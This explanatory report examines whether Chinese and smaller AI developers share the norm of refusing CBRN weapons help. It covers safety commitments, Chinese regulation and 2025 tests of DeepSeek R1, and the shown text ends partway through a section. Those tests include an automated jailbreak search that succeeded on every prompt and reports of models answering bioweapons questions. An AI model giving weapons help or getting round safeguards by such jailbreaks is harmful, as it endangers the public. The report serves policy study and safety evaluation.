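# Whether Chinese and smaller AI developers share the norm of refusing weapons help

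## The norm, and what would show that it has spread

Large language models are computer programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, train their models to refuse certain requests, and are especially strict about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The weapons-refusal norm is the shared expectation that an AI model will not help anyone make or use such weapons.

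How widely developers share the norm matters because someone whom Claude refuses to help can put the same question to another capable model a minute later. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai in China, Mistral in France and xAI in the United States all build such models. A developer might have its models refuse out of conviction, because a law requires it, or because everyone else does, and a list of refused questions looks the same in each case. Judging whether the norm has spread therefore requires being clear about what a refusal is and what counts as sharing a norm.

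### Where a refusal comes from

A language model generates its answer one fragment at a time, and billions of numerical settings, called weights, determine which fragment comes next. The developer first tunes the weights on a large body of text, then trains the model further to behave as an assistant should. The model learns to refuse during this later training, in which the developer rewards replies that decline dangerous requests and penalizes replies that comply, until declining becomes the likely response to requests of that kind. Anthropic does part of this training with a written set of principles, its constitution. Fortune (2026) reported that the model critiques and revises its own answers against these principles, so the company does not depend on human feedback alone.

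This training gives the model a tendency to refuse that isn't guaranteed to cover every wording of a request, and people look for the gaps. An input designed to get an answer that the training should have prevented is called a jailbreak.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can also filter what users send and what the model returns. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes classifiers that monitor inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow class of potentially harmful information. Such filters are serving-layer guardrails, which can stop an exchange regardless of what the model would have written.

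Both filters and training can cause over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it resembles a dangerous one. In biology, the two are often very similar. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on one of its strongest models by about 85% to reduce false positives, but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons. Fewer refusals therefore do not necessarily mean that a developer has become careless about weapons.

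A company that hosts its model has other means of control as well. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats monitoring and policy enforcement as layers separate from the model's own behaviour. As an example of such enforcement, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", CBS News reported.

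Most of these safeguards no longer apply when a developer publishes the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own hardware and alter it. The download includes the trained refusal, which is part of the weights. It doesn't include the filter, which is a separate program on the company's servers, or the company's ability to monitor use and close accounts. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further, which may remove the refusal.

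Testing also gets harder, because one model can have two valid refusal rates depending on how it is tested. The refusal rate, the usual measure, is the share of a fixed set of prompts that a model declines to answer in substance. Sending the prompts to a company's own app measures the combined effect of training and filters, while running the downloaded weights measures the effect of training alone.

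### The rule at its strictest

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. It contains what the company calls hard constraints, one of which, according to Fortune, is never to provide meaningful assistance with a bioweapons attack. Elsewhere Claude has to balance helpfulness against harm, but this prohibition is absolute.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as a reorganisation around five values, including harm minimisation. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the "red-line principles" unchanged. In the October 2025 version, those principles rule out any use of OpenAI's models to create biological or nuclear weapons (OpenAI,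 2025).

The working rule in that 2025 version is listed under information hazards. The model should not give detailed, actionable steps towards serious harm, which OpenAI says includes any steps for creating, obtaining, magnifying or deploying CBRN weapons. The rule has the document's highest rank, "root", so neither users nor businesses building on the model can switch it off. In OpenAI's examples, the model should say yes when a user asks whether the United States regulates the Ebola virus as a dangerous pathogen, but should reply in one line that it cannot help when a user asks for help producing a biological threat agent.

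The only material that OpenAI bars its model from producing in any circumstance is sexual content involving minors. It classes weapons information as restricted content, which the model may still translate or summarise when a user supplies the text, provided it adds nothing dangerous and does not repair harmful instructions. The model may not supply anything new, even for legitimate research.

Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI relies on rules for how its models should act, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. Their positions on weapons are nearly the same. Neither document is strong evidence of how the models behave, and OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

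Biology gets most of the attention in this area. Anthropic reviewed the safety frameworks that leading developers had published by July 2025 and found that all of them referred to biological risk. In these documents, a company lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic said it was concerned because a virus, unlike most weapons, can spread far beyond its first target, and because cheaper, more standardised laboratory supplies have removed some of the material obstacles that used to protect the public. Lack of knowledge is therefore a larger share of what stands in an attacker's way, and a language model can supply that knowledge.

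There is some evidence for the worry, but it is incomplete. Anthropic ran trials in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and the groups with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors. But producing a weapon takes much more than a written plan, and an earlier laboratory trial of basic techniques, with just eight participants, found no benefit from the model. In its 2025 report on the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that the possibility of AI helping individuals to obtain and deploy CBRN weapons "remains uncertain and not yet empirically established". Stronger models have since replaced Opus 4. Still, the companies adopted the rule as a precaution, before any proof of harm,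 unlike the prohibition that scholars most often study, which took shape after Hiroshima.

### Taboo, tradition or prudence

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, argued that this is partly because a moral prohibition grew up around the weapons. She allowed that luck also played a part, but called the common explanation, deterrence through fear of retaliation, "either wrong or incomplete". A taboo, in this sense, is a prohibition that people keep because the act seems unthinkable, not because they weigh the consequences each time. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?*, quotes a definition of it as "a particularly forceful kind of normative prohibition".

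In her 2007 book of the same title, Tannenwald looked for the taboo in four cases where American leaders considered using nuclear weapons: Japan in 1945, the Korean War, the Vietnam War and the Gulf War of 1991. They used them only against Japan. Neither North Vietnam nor Iraq could have retaliated with nuclear weapons, so fear of nuclear retaliation by the enemy is a poor explanation for American restraint in those two wars. Tannenwald also points out that military plans, national policies and alliances all allowed for nuclear use, and that many reasonable observers expected it at some point in the Cold War.

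Other scholars accept the record of non-use but doubt that a taboo explains it. The political scientist T. V. Paul calls it a tradition, which he argues grew out of leaders' concern for their reputations and binds them less tightly than a taboo would. *Atomic Aversion* (2013), a survey experiment by Press, Sagan and Valentino, found that the American public had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons, with few features of a taboo. People's views depended mostly on how militarily useful the weapons would be.

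These findings do not directly contradict each other, because the survey measures what citizens say about an imagined war, while Tannenwald reconstructed what officials did in real ones. But a nuclear strike is not unthinkable to a leader who considers one, which leaves room for Paul's milder reading. The dispute matters because a taboo should hold even if the balance of advantage changes, while restraint based on prudence would last only as long as leaders calculate that it serves them.

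Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, offer a way to look for a norm without simply counting behaviour. They define a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity", and say that a sense of "ought" distinguishes norms from other rules. Nobody can observe that sense directly, but people show it when they condemn those who break a norm, or feel obliged to explain why they broke it themselves. They give the example of the United States, which would have had no need to justify keeping land mines in South Korea without an emerging norm against mines.

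Norms also have a life cycle, which Finnemore and Sikkink divide into three stages. During emergence, committed advocates try to persuade others that a practice is wrong. If they win over a critical mass, a cascade follows, and many actors adopt the norm in quick succession, largely to gain reputation and acceptance. In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. A taboo in Tannenwald's sense is a norm at this stage. The theory concerns states, so applying it to companies is an extension, but not a far-fetched one, because Finnemore and Sikkink themselves draw on research about norms within a single society, including a study of how gentlemen in the American South gave up duelling.

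For AI developers, the stages imply that matching behaviour is weak evidence of a matching norm, because law, fear of lawsuits and scandal, or imitation can also produce it. If a government requires companies to block certain content, their models will refuse whether or not anyone at the company thinks the request is wrong, and the refusals may lapse in markets where the law doesn't apply. Among the goals of the Model Spec, OpenAI lists maintaining its "license to operate" by protecting itself from legal and reputational harm, so even one of the strictest rules is partly prudential. A late entrant can quickly copy the market leader's usage policy, and a developer that trains its model on another model's answers may pick up some refusals without deciding to. Imitation is an ambiguous case because a cascade depends partly on it. A company that copies a rule for appearance's sake may come to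 believe in it, or may drop it once outside scrutiny ends.

### Four tests

If behaviour alone cannot settle whether a developer shares the norm, we can examine how it acts when conviction and convenience would lead to different choices. Four tests follow from this.

A developer can declare the norm in a usage policy, a signed commitment or a model spec. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier developers around the world have begun to publish model specs. A declaration takes little effort, but critics can cite it against the company. Declarations can also have exceptions, as when many states that joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned chemical and bacteriological warfare, reserved the right to reply in kind. Silence is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the developer is indifferent or that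 it thinks the point too obvious to mention, as it would if it had fully internalised the norm.

The evidence of whether a developer practises the norm is how its model responds to undisguised requests for help with a weapon. The nuclear parallel is the record of non-use in war since 1945. Like that record, a high refusal rate is compatible with every explanation for the restraint. A low rate is more informative, because a developer that has declared the norm and whose model answers such requests has either not tried very hard to prevent this or not checked.

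The third test is whether the norm holds under pressure and after release. Users of a hosted model may try jailbreaks or simply keep asking, and Anthropic's own standard for its CBRN safeguards is that they should withstand "persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Developers also face commercial pressure, because every refusal risks annoying a paying customer. American leaders faced a comparable test during the wars in Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf, which gave them reasons to make an exception to the norm against using nuclear weapons. A developer that publishes a model's weights also lets strangers decide how to use it. President Eisenhower similarly relied on the restraint of others when he authorised commanders to use nuclear weapons in emergencies if they could not reach him, as the Union of Concerned Scientists recounts. For a developer that publishes weights, the test is whether it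 studied beforehand what people could do with the model and acted on what it found.

The last test is whether the developer answers for breaches. When outsiders show that a model has given weapons help, the company can fix and explain the fault, dispute the finding, or ignore it. This test comes closest to the "ought" in Finnemore and Sikkink's definition. Even a denial is some evidence of the norm, because whoever denies the act concedes that it would have been wrong. After the sarin attack on Ghouta in August 2013, the Syrian government denied responsibility, and within weeks it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The episode is good evidence that a norm against chemical weapons existed, but poor evidence that Syria had accepted it, because Syria joined under threat of American air strikes.

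## The safety commitments Chinese companies signed in 2024

Chinese AI companies signed two sets of safety commitments in 2024, one organised by foreign governments and one from their own industry. As Syria's case showed, a signature is weak evidence of belief, but the wording does establish what the signer has agreed to be held to. If Chinese developers had adopted the norm of refusing weapons help as a declared rule by then, one would expect to find it in these documents.

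### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI. The only Chinese company was Zhipu, a Beijing start-up now called Z.ai, whose presence the UK government highlighted in its press release. Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, writes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) that the organisers approached other Chinese companies before the summit, and that their absence did not necessarily reflect a lack of interest.

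The commitments are voluntary. The only one with a deadline required each company to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The rest consists of eight numbered clauses, which AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Under clause I, companies assess a model's risks before they deploy it, including how well their safeguards work against foreseeable misuse. Under clause II, they set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples. Clause III covers ways to stay below a threshold, such as "modifying system behaviours" or guarding unreleased weights against theft. In clause IV, the companies promise to set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. "In the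 extreme", they will not develop or deploy a model if no safeguard can bring the risk back below the threshold.

In the remaining clauses, companies agree to keep improving their methods (V), assign people and money to the work (VI), publish how they are carrying it out unless that would increase the danger or reveal sensitive commercial information (VII), and explain what part outsiders play (VIII). A preamble lists some current good practices, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, and rewarding outsiders who report problems.

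The commitments do not contain the words "weapon", "chemical" or "biological". According to the law firm Freshfields, 27 countries and the European Union agreed a ministerial statement at the same summit that gave help with acquiring chemical or biological weapons as a possible example of a severe risk. China did not join that statement. The companies' commitments come closest to the subject in clause II, which says that thresholds should fit the international agreements a company's home government has joined. China belongs to both the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention, so a Chinese signatory could hardly defend a threshold that tolerated help with either kind of weapon, although the commitments do not state this explicitly.

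The commitments also do not require a model to refuse anything. A company could modify a model's behaviour by training it to refuse, but it could equally keep the model off the market or restrict who may use it.

The commitments require companies to stop release past a certain threshold, but each company decides where its own threshold lies. They also cover only "frontier" models, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A developer a few months behind the leaders could argue that none of its models qualifies, even if one of them could give real help with a weapon.

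Two more Chinese firms, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed on 7 February 2025, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). That brought the total to twenty companies, three of them Chinese. Signatories had promised to publish a framework by the summit in France, which was due the following week, so the new signatories had a few days to publish theirs. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not sign.

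### The Alliance commitments

Far more Chinese companies signed the domestic document. In December 2024, seventeen companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium that works under the guidance of China's industry ministry. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the same ministry, runs the alliance's secretariat. The signatories included Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and all three Chinese companies that eventually signed the Seoul text. The English translation, AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), lists DeepSeek as "DeepQuest". Moonshot is missing from this first list of signatories too.

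There are six commitments:

1. Put someone in charge of safety, build a team, set "realistic safety risk baselines", and take "appropriate safety measures" when releasing models as open source.
2. Have experts red-team each model before its release or update. For large models, priority goes to general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law.
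3. Protect training data, trade secrets and users' privacy.
4. Secure the hardware and software that the systems run on.
5. Tell the public what a model can do, where its limits lie and what risks it carries.
6. Research the risks of new applications such as AI agents and robots, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements".

The commitments also don't mention biological weapons or any wider category that would obviously include them. The closest they come to requiring refusals is a phrase in the third commitment about preventing "unauthorized outputs", which in context means leaks of confidential data. They don't specify when a company must stop a release. A company could use its risk baselines to decide this, but it hasn't promised to hold back a model that exceeds them. As written, the six commitments would allow a signatory to publish the weights of a model that answers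 weapons questions, as long as it had taken the measures it considered appropriate.

Singer nevertheless reads the two documents as a sign of convergence. Both sets of signatories promise red-teaming, openness about what their models can and cannot do, and internal structures for safety. Some of the language is identical, and Singer concludes that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. Singer also argues that a domestic version gives an idea the Chinese roots it needs to gain legitimacy at home, and that it often comes before China joins the international version. For example, China launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the British-led Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023.

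The ministry's backing also gives the pledge more weight than a typical industry statement. Working groups in the same alliance produced recommendations and a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020, and Singer says these became the foundation for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

But Singer also notes that the texts differ. The Seoul signatories mainly agreed to draw red lines and say what they would do on reaching them. The Chinese signatories drew no red lines but made fuller promises about data, infrastructure and open source. Singer suggests that Beijing may have seen red lines as too restrictive when it wanted to show that it welcomed AI. This difference matters more for the weapons-refusal norm than the similarities do, because a company can faithfully follow the risk-management procedure both groups share without ever deciding to refuse weapons help.

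### What the signatories delivered

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT's president and representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions released an expanded version of the 2024 commitments, called the China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework. They released it under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of research institutions that serves as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The security news site Secrss (2025) carried the announcement and the full text in Chinese and English.

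The drafters kept most of the six commitments almost word for word and added a seventh on international cooperation. The important change is in the sixth, where they replaced the passage about bias and uncontrollable agents with a promise to assess how people might abuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent its abuse "in high-risk scenarios". That wording would cover weapons help, but it would also cover fraud or hacking, and the drafters gave no examples.

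Three months later, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) took a less favorable view than Singer had in January. In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an article for the online magazine AI Frontiers, they wrote that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from this second round. They added that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though they acknowledged that compliance was patchy worldwide. CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website.

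In a reply beneath the article by Elmgren and colleagues, a reader called it "highly misleading". The reader said no company had signed the second round yet because it was only the alliance's plan for future work. The reader added that in July 2025, seven months after signing the original commitments, DeepSeek and other major companies had disclosed how they had carried them out.

Both sides are partly right. The July text is more than a work plan, because it lists first-person pledges that the network's members adopt "as our code of conduct". But the published version names no companies, and CAICT described the next step as working with the signatory companies on disclosure and testing, so DeepSeek's absence from the text is poor evidence that it backed out. The disclosures count in its favour, since a company that reports on its promises is at least treating them as promises. They are little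 evidence about weapons, though, because the commitments do not mention weapons.

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because signatories promised to publish a safety framework, but trackers disagree about whether Z.ai has done so. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, recorded in November 2025 that Z.ai had published its framework and was still implementing it. A month later, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, listed twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, none of them Chinese. Timing doesn't explain the disagreement, since METR's list is the later one. More likely, the two organisations differ over what counts as a framework, and the institute also relied partly on companies' answers to its own survey. By METR's count, eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had still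 not published a framework ten months after the deadline. The eight include Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI, but also non-Chinese companies such as IBM and Samsung.

The most detailed Chinese framework of 2025 came from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had signed neither document. In July, the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework and an analysis of the risks from various Chinese and foreign models. Elmgren and colleagues call this a significant step because Chinese evaluators had previously paid little attention to dangers such as the spread of CBRN weapons. The framework does not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba, but Chinese developers looking for a method for managing risk no longer have to borrow one from abroad.

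*Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, describes a risk policy that DeepSeek published in December 2026. The policy covers chemical and biological risks and is the kind of document that the Seoul signatories promised, although DeepSeek had not signed. MiniMax, which had signed, restricted some capabilities in the public version of its new M4 model and offered them separately to a small group of Chinese research institutions. However, the dangers MiniMax described were broken encryption and exploited software flaws, not biological ones.

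### What the Chinese state asks for

Chinese law does require developers to make their models refuse certain requests. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service to the public in China must generally register it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and show that the service is safe. This mainly means showing that the model won't produce material the state prohibits, above all political material. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) writes of the Communist Party's "unwavering focus" on "information content risks".

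This system gives every registered developer practice in training refusals and building filters, and the general ban on illegal content may well cover requests for weapons help. But the duty does not extend to users abroad, and a developer that trains its model to refuse only what the censors check has no reason to cover dangerous virology requests thoroughly.

In September 2025, TC260, a standards body that works under the CAC's guidance, issued version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists the misuse of AI for CBRN weapons as a risk. TC260 also introduced a scale for grading risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes five levels, from "low" to "extremely serious". The grade depends on where a system is used, how capable it is and how widely it has spread.

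The framework is not binding, according to the Carnegie Endowment, which values it as a guide to how China's policy community thinks and a possible preview of technical standards. The CAC has not hurried to issue new binding rules since its rules on generative AI. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the regulator instead maintains its influence through yearly updates to the framework.

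TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), an update published on 14 September, acknowledges that users can strip the safeguards from an open model and that the developer cannot then repair every copy. It also calls for research into shared rules for catastrophic AI risks, while describing innovation as the first priority. In a news interview, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said that the framework is guidance and not mandatory law, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they judge a company. A cautious firm therefore has a reason to comply, though the framework gives no one the power to punish a firm that doesn't.

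China's binding measures have focused on issues other than weapons misuse. Enforcement intensified in 2026, but China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes this to requirements to label AI-generated content and to new rules for particular sectors. China also added a passage on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, but according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the passage creates no new obligations for developers. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that under an opinion the Supreme People's Court issued in the autumn, the provider of a generative AI program is liable for harm only if it was at fault. A developer that had taken reasonable care would therefore have a defence if its chatbot had helped a poisoner. What counts as reasonable care against weapons misuse remains unsettled, and a court might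 well look to TC260's guidance.

Guidance is most likely to become binding through technical standards, which so far show the same priorities. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists six areas that TC260 named for 2026, including agent safety, chatbots that imitate people, safety guardrails and data protection. CBRN misuse is not a separate item, though a standard on guardrails could cover it. A draft standard for classifying and grading the risks of AI applications followed in July, according to China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026). The authorities also began building a safety benchmark for large models that month. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) gives data leaks and hallucinations as the concerns behind it.

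Chinese authorities evidently regard weapons misuse as a real danger, but they have yet to make a specific rule that a model must refuse to help. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report from the World Internet Conference, a body close to the CAC, that proposes joint international restrictions on the use of AI in sensitive CBRN and missile-related fields. According to a September 2026 headline in the newsletter's archive, China's AI regulator has also flagged risks where AI meets biology.

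### Applying the four tests

Chinese developers promised to manage risk in the commitments they signed in 2024, but did not specifically promise to refuse weapons help. Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI also promised to stop at a limit they would set themselves. The Western companies that signed in Seoul made no specific promise about weapons there either, but OpenAI and Anthropic explicitly rule out weapons help in separate documents. The Chinese companies' joint pledges also have to be read alongside what each company has published individually, and DeepSeek's December 2026 policy is the clearest sign that some are becoming more specific. It seems unlikely that weapons were left out of the earlier texts because they were too obvious to mention, since those texts cover trade secrets and performance in finance and law.

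Pledges can't show whether the companies practise the norm, but there is some evidence of their motives. Delegates from the Asia Society, an American nonprofit, spoke to people in the industry at the Shanghai conference in 2026. The society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) concludes that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, not as a research priority in its own right. If that is correct, their refusals should be most dependable where a regulator checks, which at present means political content on services inside China.

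The commitments are weakest on the release of model weights. The Alliance text asks only for "appropriate safety measures" for open source, and the companies decide what is appropriate. The Seoul text is stricter, because a signatory that set a threshold for weapons help would have to withhold any open-weight model that crossed it. That clause means little until the company publishes its threshold, and by METR's count none of the three Chinese signatories had done so by the end of 2025.

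Neither pledge makes anyone responsible for investigating breaches. The Alliance signatories accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", and the Seoul signatories promise public transparency, but a company that breaks its word risks only embarrassment, though that still matters. The reader who defended DeepSeek in AI Frontiers argued that the company had kept its word, not that the commitments were unimportant or that foreigners had no business asking about them. Finnemore and Sikkink treat this kind of justification as evidence that a norm exists. However, the norm in that exchange was that companies should report on their safety work, and neither side mentioned weapons.

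## Tests of DeepSeek's models in 2025

In January 2025, a month after signing the Alliance's safety commitments, DeepSeek released its R1 model and published the weights. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out its working before answering. It rivalled leading American models in mathematics, reportedly at a fraction of their cost. Researchers outside China soon began testing whether it would refuse dangerous requests.

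DeepSeek has since released stronger models, including V4, and R1's scores don't show how those models behave. But the 2025 tests did much to create the impression that Chinese models will help anyone with anything. They are also early evidence of how DeepSeek acted on the commitments it had just signed, which included red-teaming.

### Anthropic's bioweapons questions

The most quoted result came from a February 2025 interview that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave to ChinaTalk, a podcast about China and technology. He said Anthropic tests whether models can produce information about bioweapons that people cannot find on Google or easily find in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model had done the worst of basically any model the company had tested, because it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever against generating this information".

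Amodei did not specify which DeepSeek model Anthropic had tested, describe the questions or give any scores. He also did not say whether Anthropic had used DeepSeek's own service or run the downloaded weights, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek's filters were active. Amodei runs a competitor, and he spent much of the same interview arguing for tighter American controls on chip exports to China. None of this makes the claim false, but nobody outside Anthropic could check it at the time.

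Amodei also qualified the claim, saying, "I don't think today's models are literally dangerous in this way," although he thought they might be later that year or the next. He advised DeepSeek to take the risk seriously and said he would be happy for it to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

Anthropic (2025) gave more detail in a letter to the White House on 6 March. It named R1 and wrote that the model had answered "most biological weaponization questions", even when the wording made a malicious purpose clear. That is a weaker claim than "absolutely no blocks". The company added that DeepSeek did not show capabilities that bore directly on national security, and it again asked for tighter export controls.

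The first figures came in June, when Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark testified before a US House committee that deals with competition with China. *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025) describes Anthropic's test of R1-0528, an update that DeepSeek had released in late May. Anthropic gave the model 24 expert-level questions about biological weaponization that specialists had rated as concerning. R1-0528 refused four, while two Claude 4 models refused thirteen and twelve.

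A gap of eight or nine refusals in 24 is probably not due to chance. But the Claude models also answered about half of the questions, and Clark gave 50% as the expected refusal rate for such material. Some of the questions presumably had legitimate uses as well. In a written follow-up, Representative Haley Stevens wrote to Clark that American models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests". Clark (2025), in *Questions for the Record*, did not correct this claim but repeated the counts, which contradict it.

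R1 was also less capable of helping with weapons than Claude was. Clark testified that on a group of tests about pandemic pathogens, the original R1 scored about 17 out of 100 and the update about 22. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released three months before the update, scored about 50, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored over 80. The exception was the hardest questions in one weaponization test, on which the R1 models beat the newest Claude models. By September, Clark had concluded that the R1 models lacked the capabilities to create "materially new national security risks".

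According to Anthropic's evidence, then, the model usually tried to help with weapons questions but could not yet help very much. Its limited ability mattered more for the danger to the public in 2025. But the weapons-refusal norm concerns what a developer allows its model to attempt, so the model's attempts to help matter more in judging whether DeepSeek shared that norm.

### Cisco's jailbreak test

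On 31 January 2025, researchers at the American technology company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a separate test of R1. News coverage mentioned it alongside Amodei's remark, and some readers mistook the Cisco test's percentages for bioweapons scores. It had different authors, methods and questions from the test Amodei described.

Cisco tested R1 on 50 prompts drawn at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation, and chemical and biological harm. An automated program searched for a jailbreak for each prompt, and people helped check the results. The program found a jailbreak for every prompt, an attack success rate of 100%. The test cost less than $50 in total.

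Fortune (2025) reported that R1 "failed every single test". *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, soon cited the result as evidence that the model lacked robust safeguards.

The scores of the other models received less attention. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gave 36% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26% for OpenAI's o1. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* gave 96% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It also printed the 86% that belonged to OpenAI's GPT-4o, but attributed it to "GPT 1.5 Pro", a model that does not exist. With only 50 prompts, it is easy to convert the percentages back into counts:

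| Model | Developer | Attack success rate | Prompts resisted, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | 100% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 96% | 2 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 86% | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 36% | 32 |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 26% | 37 |

Cisco wrote that R1 "contrasts starkly with other leading models, which demonstrated at least partial resistance". Llama, one of those models, resisted two prompts. CX Today, a trade publication, and a reader commenting on Cisco's post both noticed that R1 had not done considerably worse than Llama or GPT-4o.

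R1, Llama and GPT-4o reportedly did about equally badly on the chemical and biological prompts. This is plausible, since Llama resisted only two of the 50 prompts overall. But the sample is too small to rank the models on weapons. Each of the six categories has about eight prompts on average, so a single prompt would change a model's score in a category by about 12 percentage points. HarmBench also groups illegal drugs with chemical and biological weapons, so a model can fail a prompt in that category by explaining how to make a drug, without helping with weapons.

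Cisco had a commercial interest too. It sells a product for testing and protecting AI systems, and it concluded that businesses should buy third-party guardrails. Its researchers have since become more cautious about this kind of measurement. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) warns that an attack success rate based on single messages may not be enough to base safety decisions on, because models rank differently when an attacker keeps the conversation going.

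### The same requests without a jailbreak

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an academic study of how R1 reasons, tested whether the model would refuse HarmBench requests when asked plainly. Another model judged whether the replies were harmful.

R1 gave harmful answers to 30% of the direct requests, compared with 18% for DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier general-purpose model. The rates for two small open-weight American models were lower, at 13.5% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and 0.5% for Google's Gemma-2-9B. R1 was the worst of the four, but most of its replies were not harmful. This makes it unlikely that DeepSeek had built in no refusals at all, which is how many people understood Cisco's 100% figure.

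These figures cover every kind of harm in HarmBench, so they do not give a refusal rate for weapons. The researchers did single out chemistry in their comments on R1's answers. They wrote that when asked how to make a hazardous substance, the model should refuse outright and leave out all chemical detail, even if the request claims an educational purpose.

DeepSeek trained R1 from the same base model as V3, so the difference between the two is the most informative part of the result. The researchers suggest that training R1 to reason may have weakened its refusals. Cisco had guessed, without testing it, that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have had a similar effect. If the researchers are right, DeepSeek may have accidentally made R1 less cautious than V3 while trying to improve its mathematics, and either did not notice or did not think this was a reason to delay the release.

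*HarmBench*, a reference page from Stanford University's AIMS group, now marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models. According to the page, some evaluators send the requests directly, while the original design wraps them in 16 kinds of attack. Two valid HarmBench scores for the same model can therefore differ widely, as R1's 30% and 100% do.

### The US government's evaluation

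The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models at the US Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published its own assessment on 30 September 2025. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, covers three DeepSeek models: R1, R1-0528 and the newer V3.1. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance.

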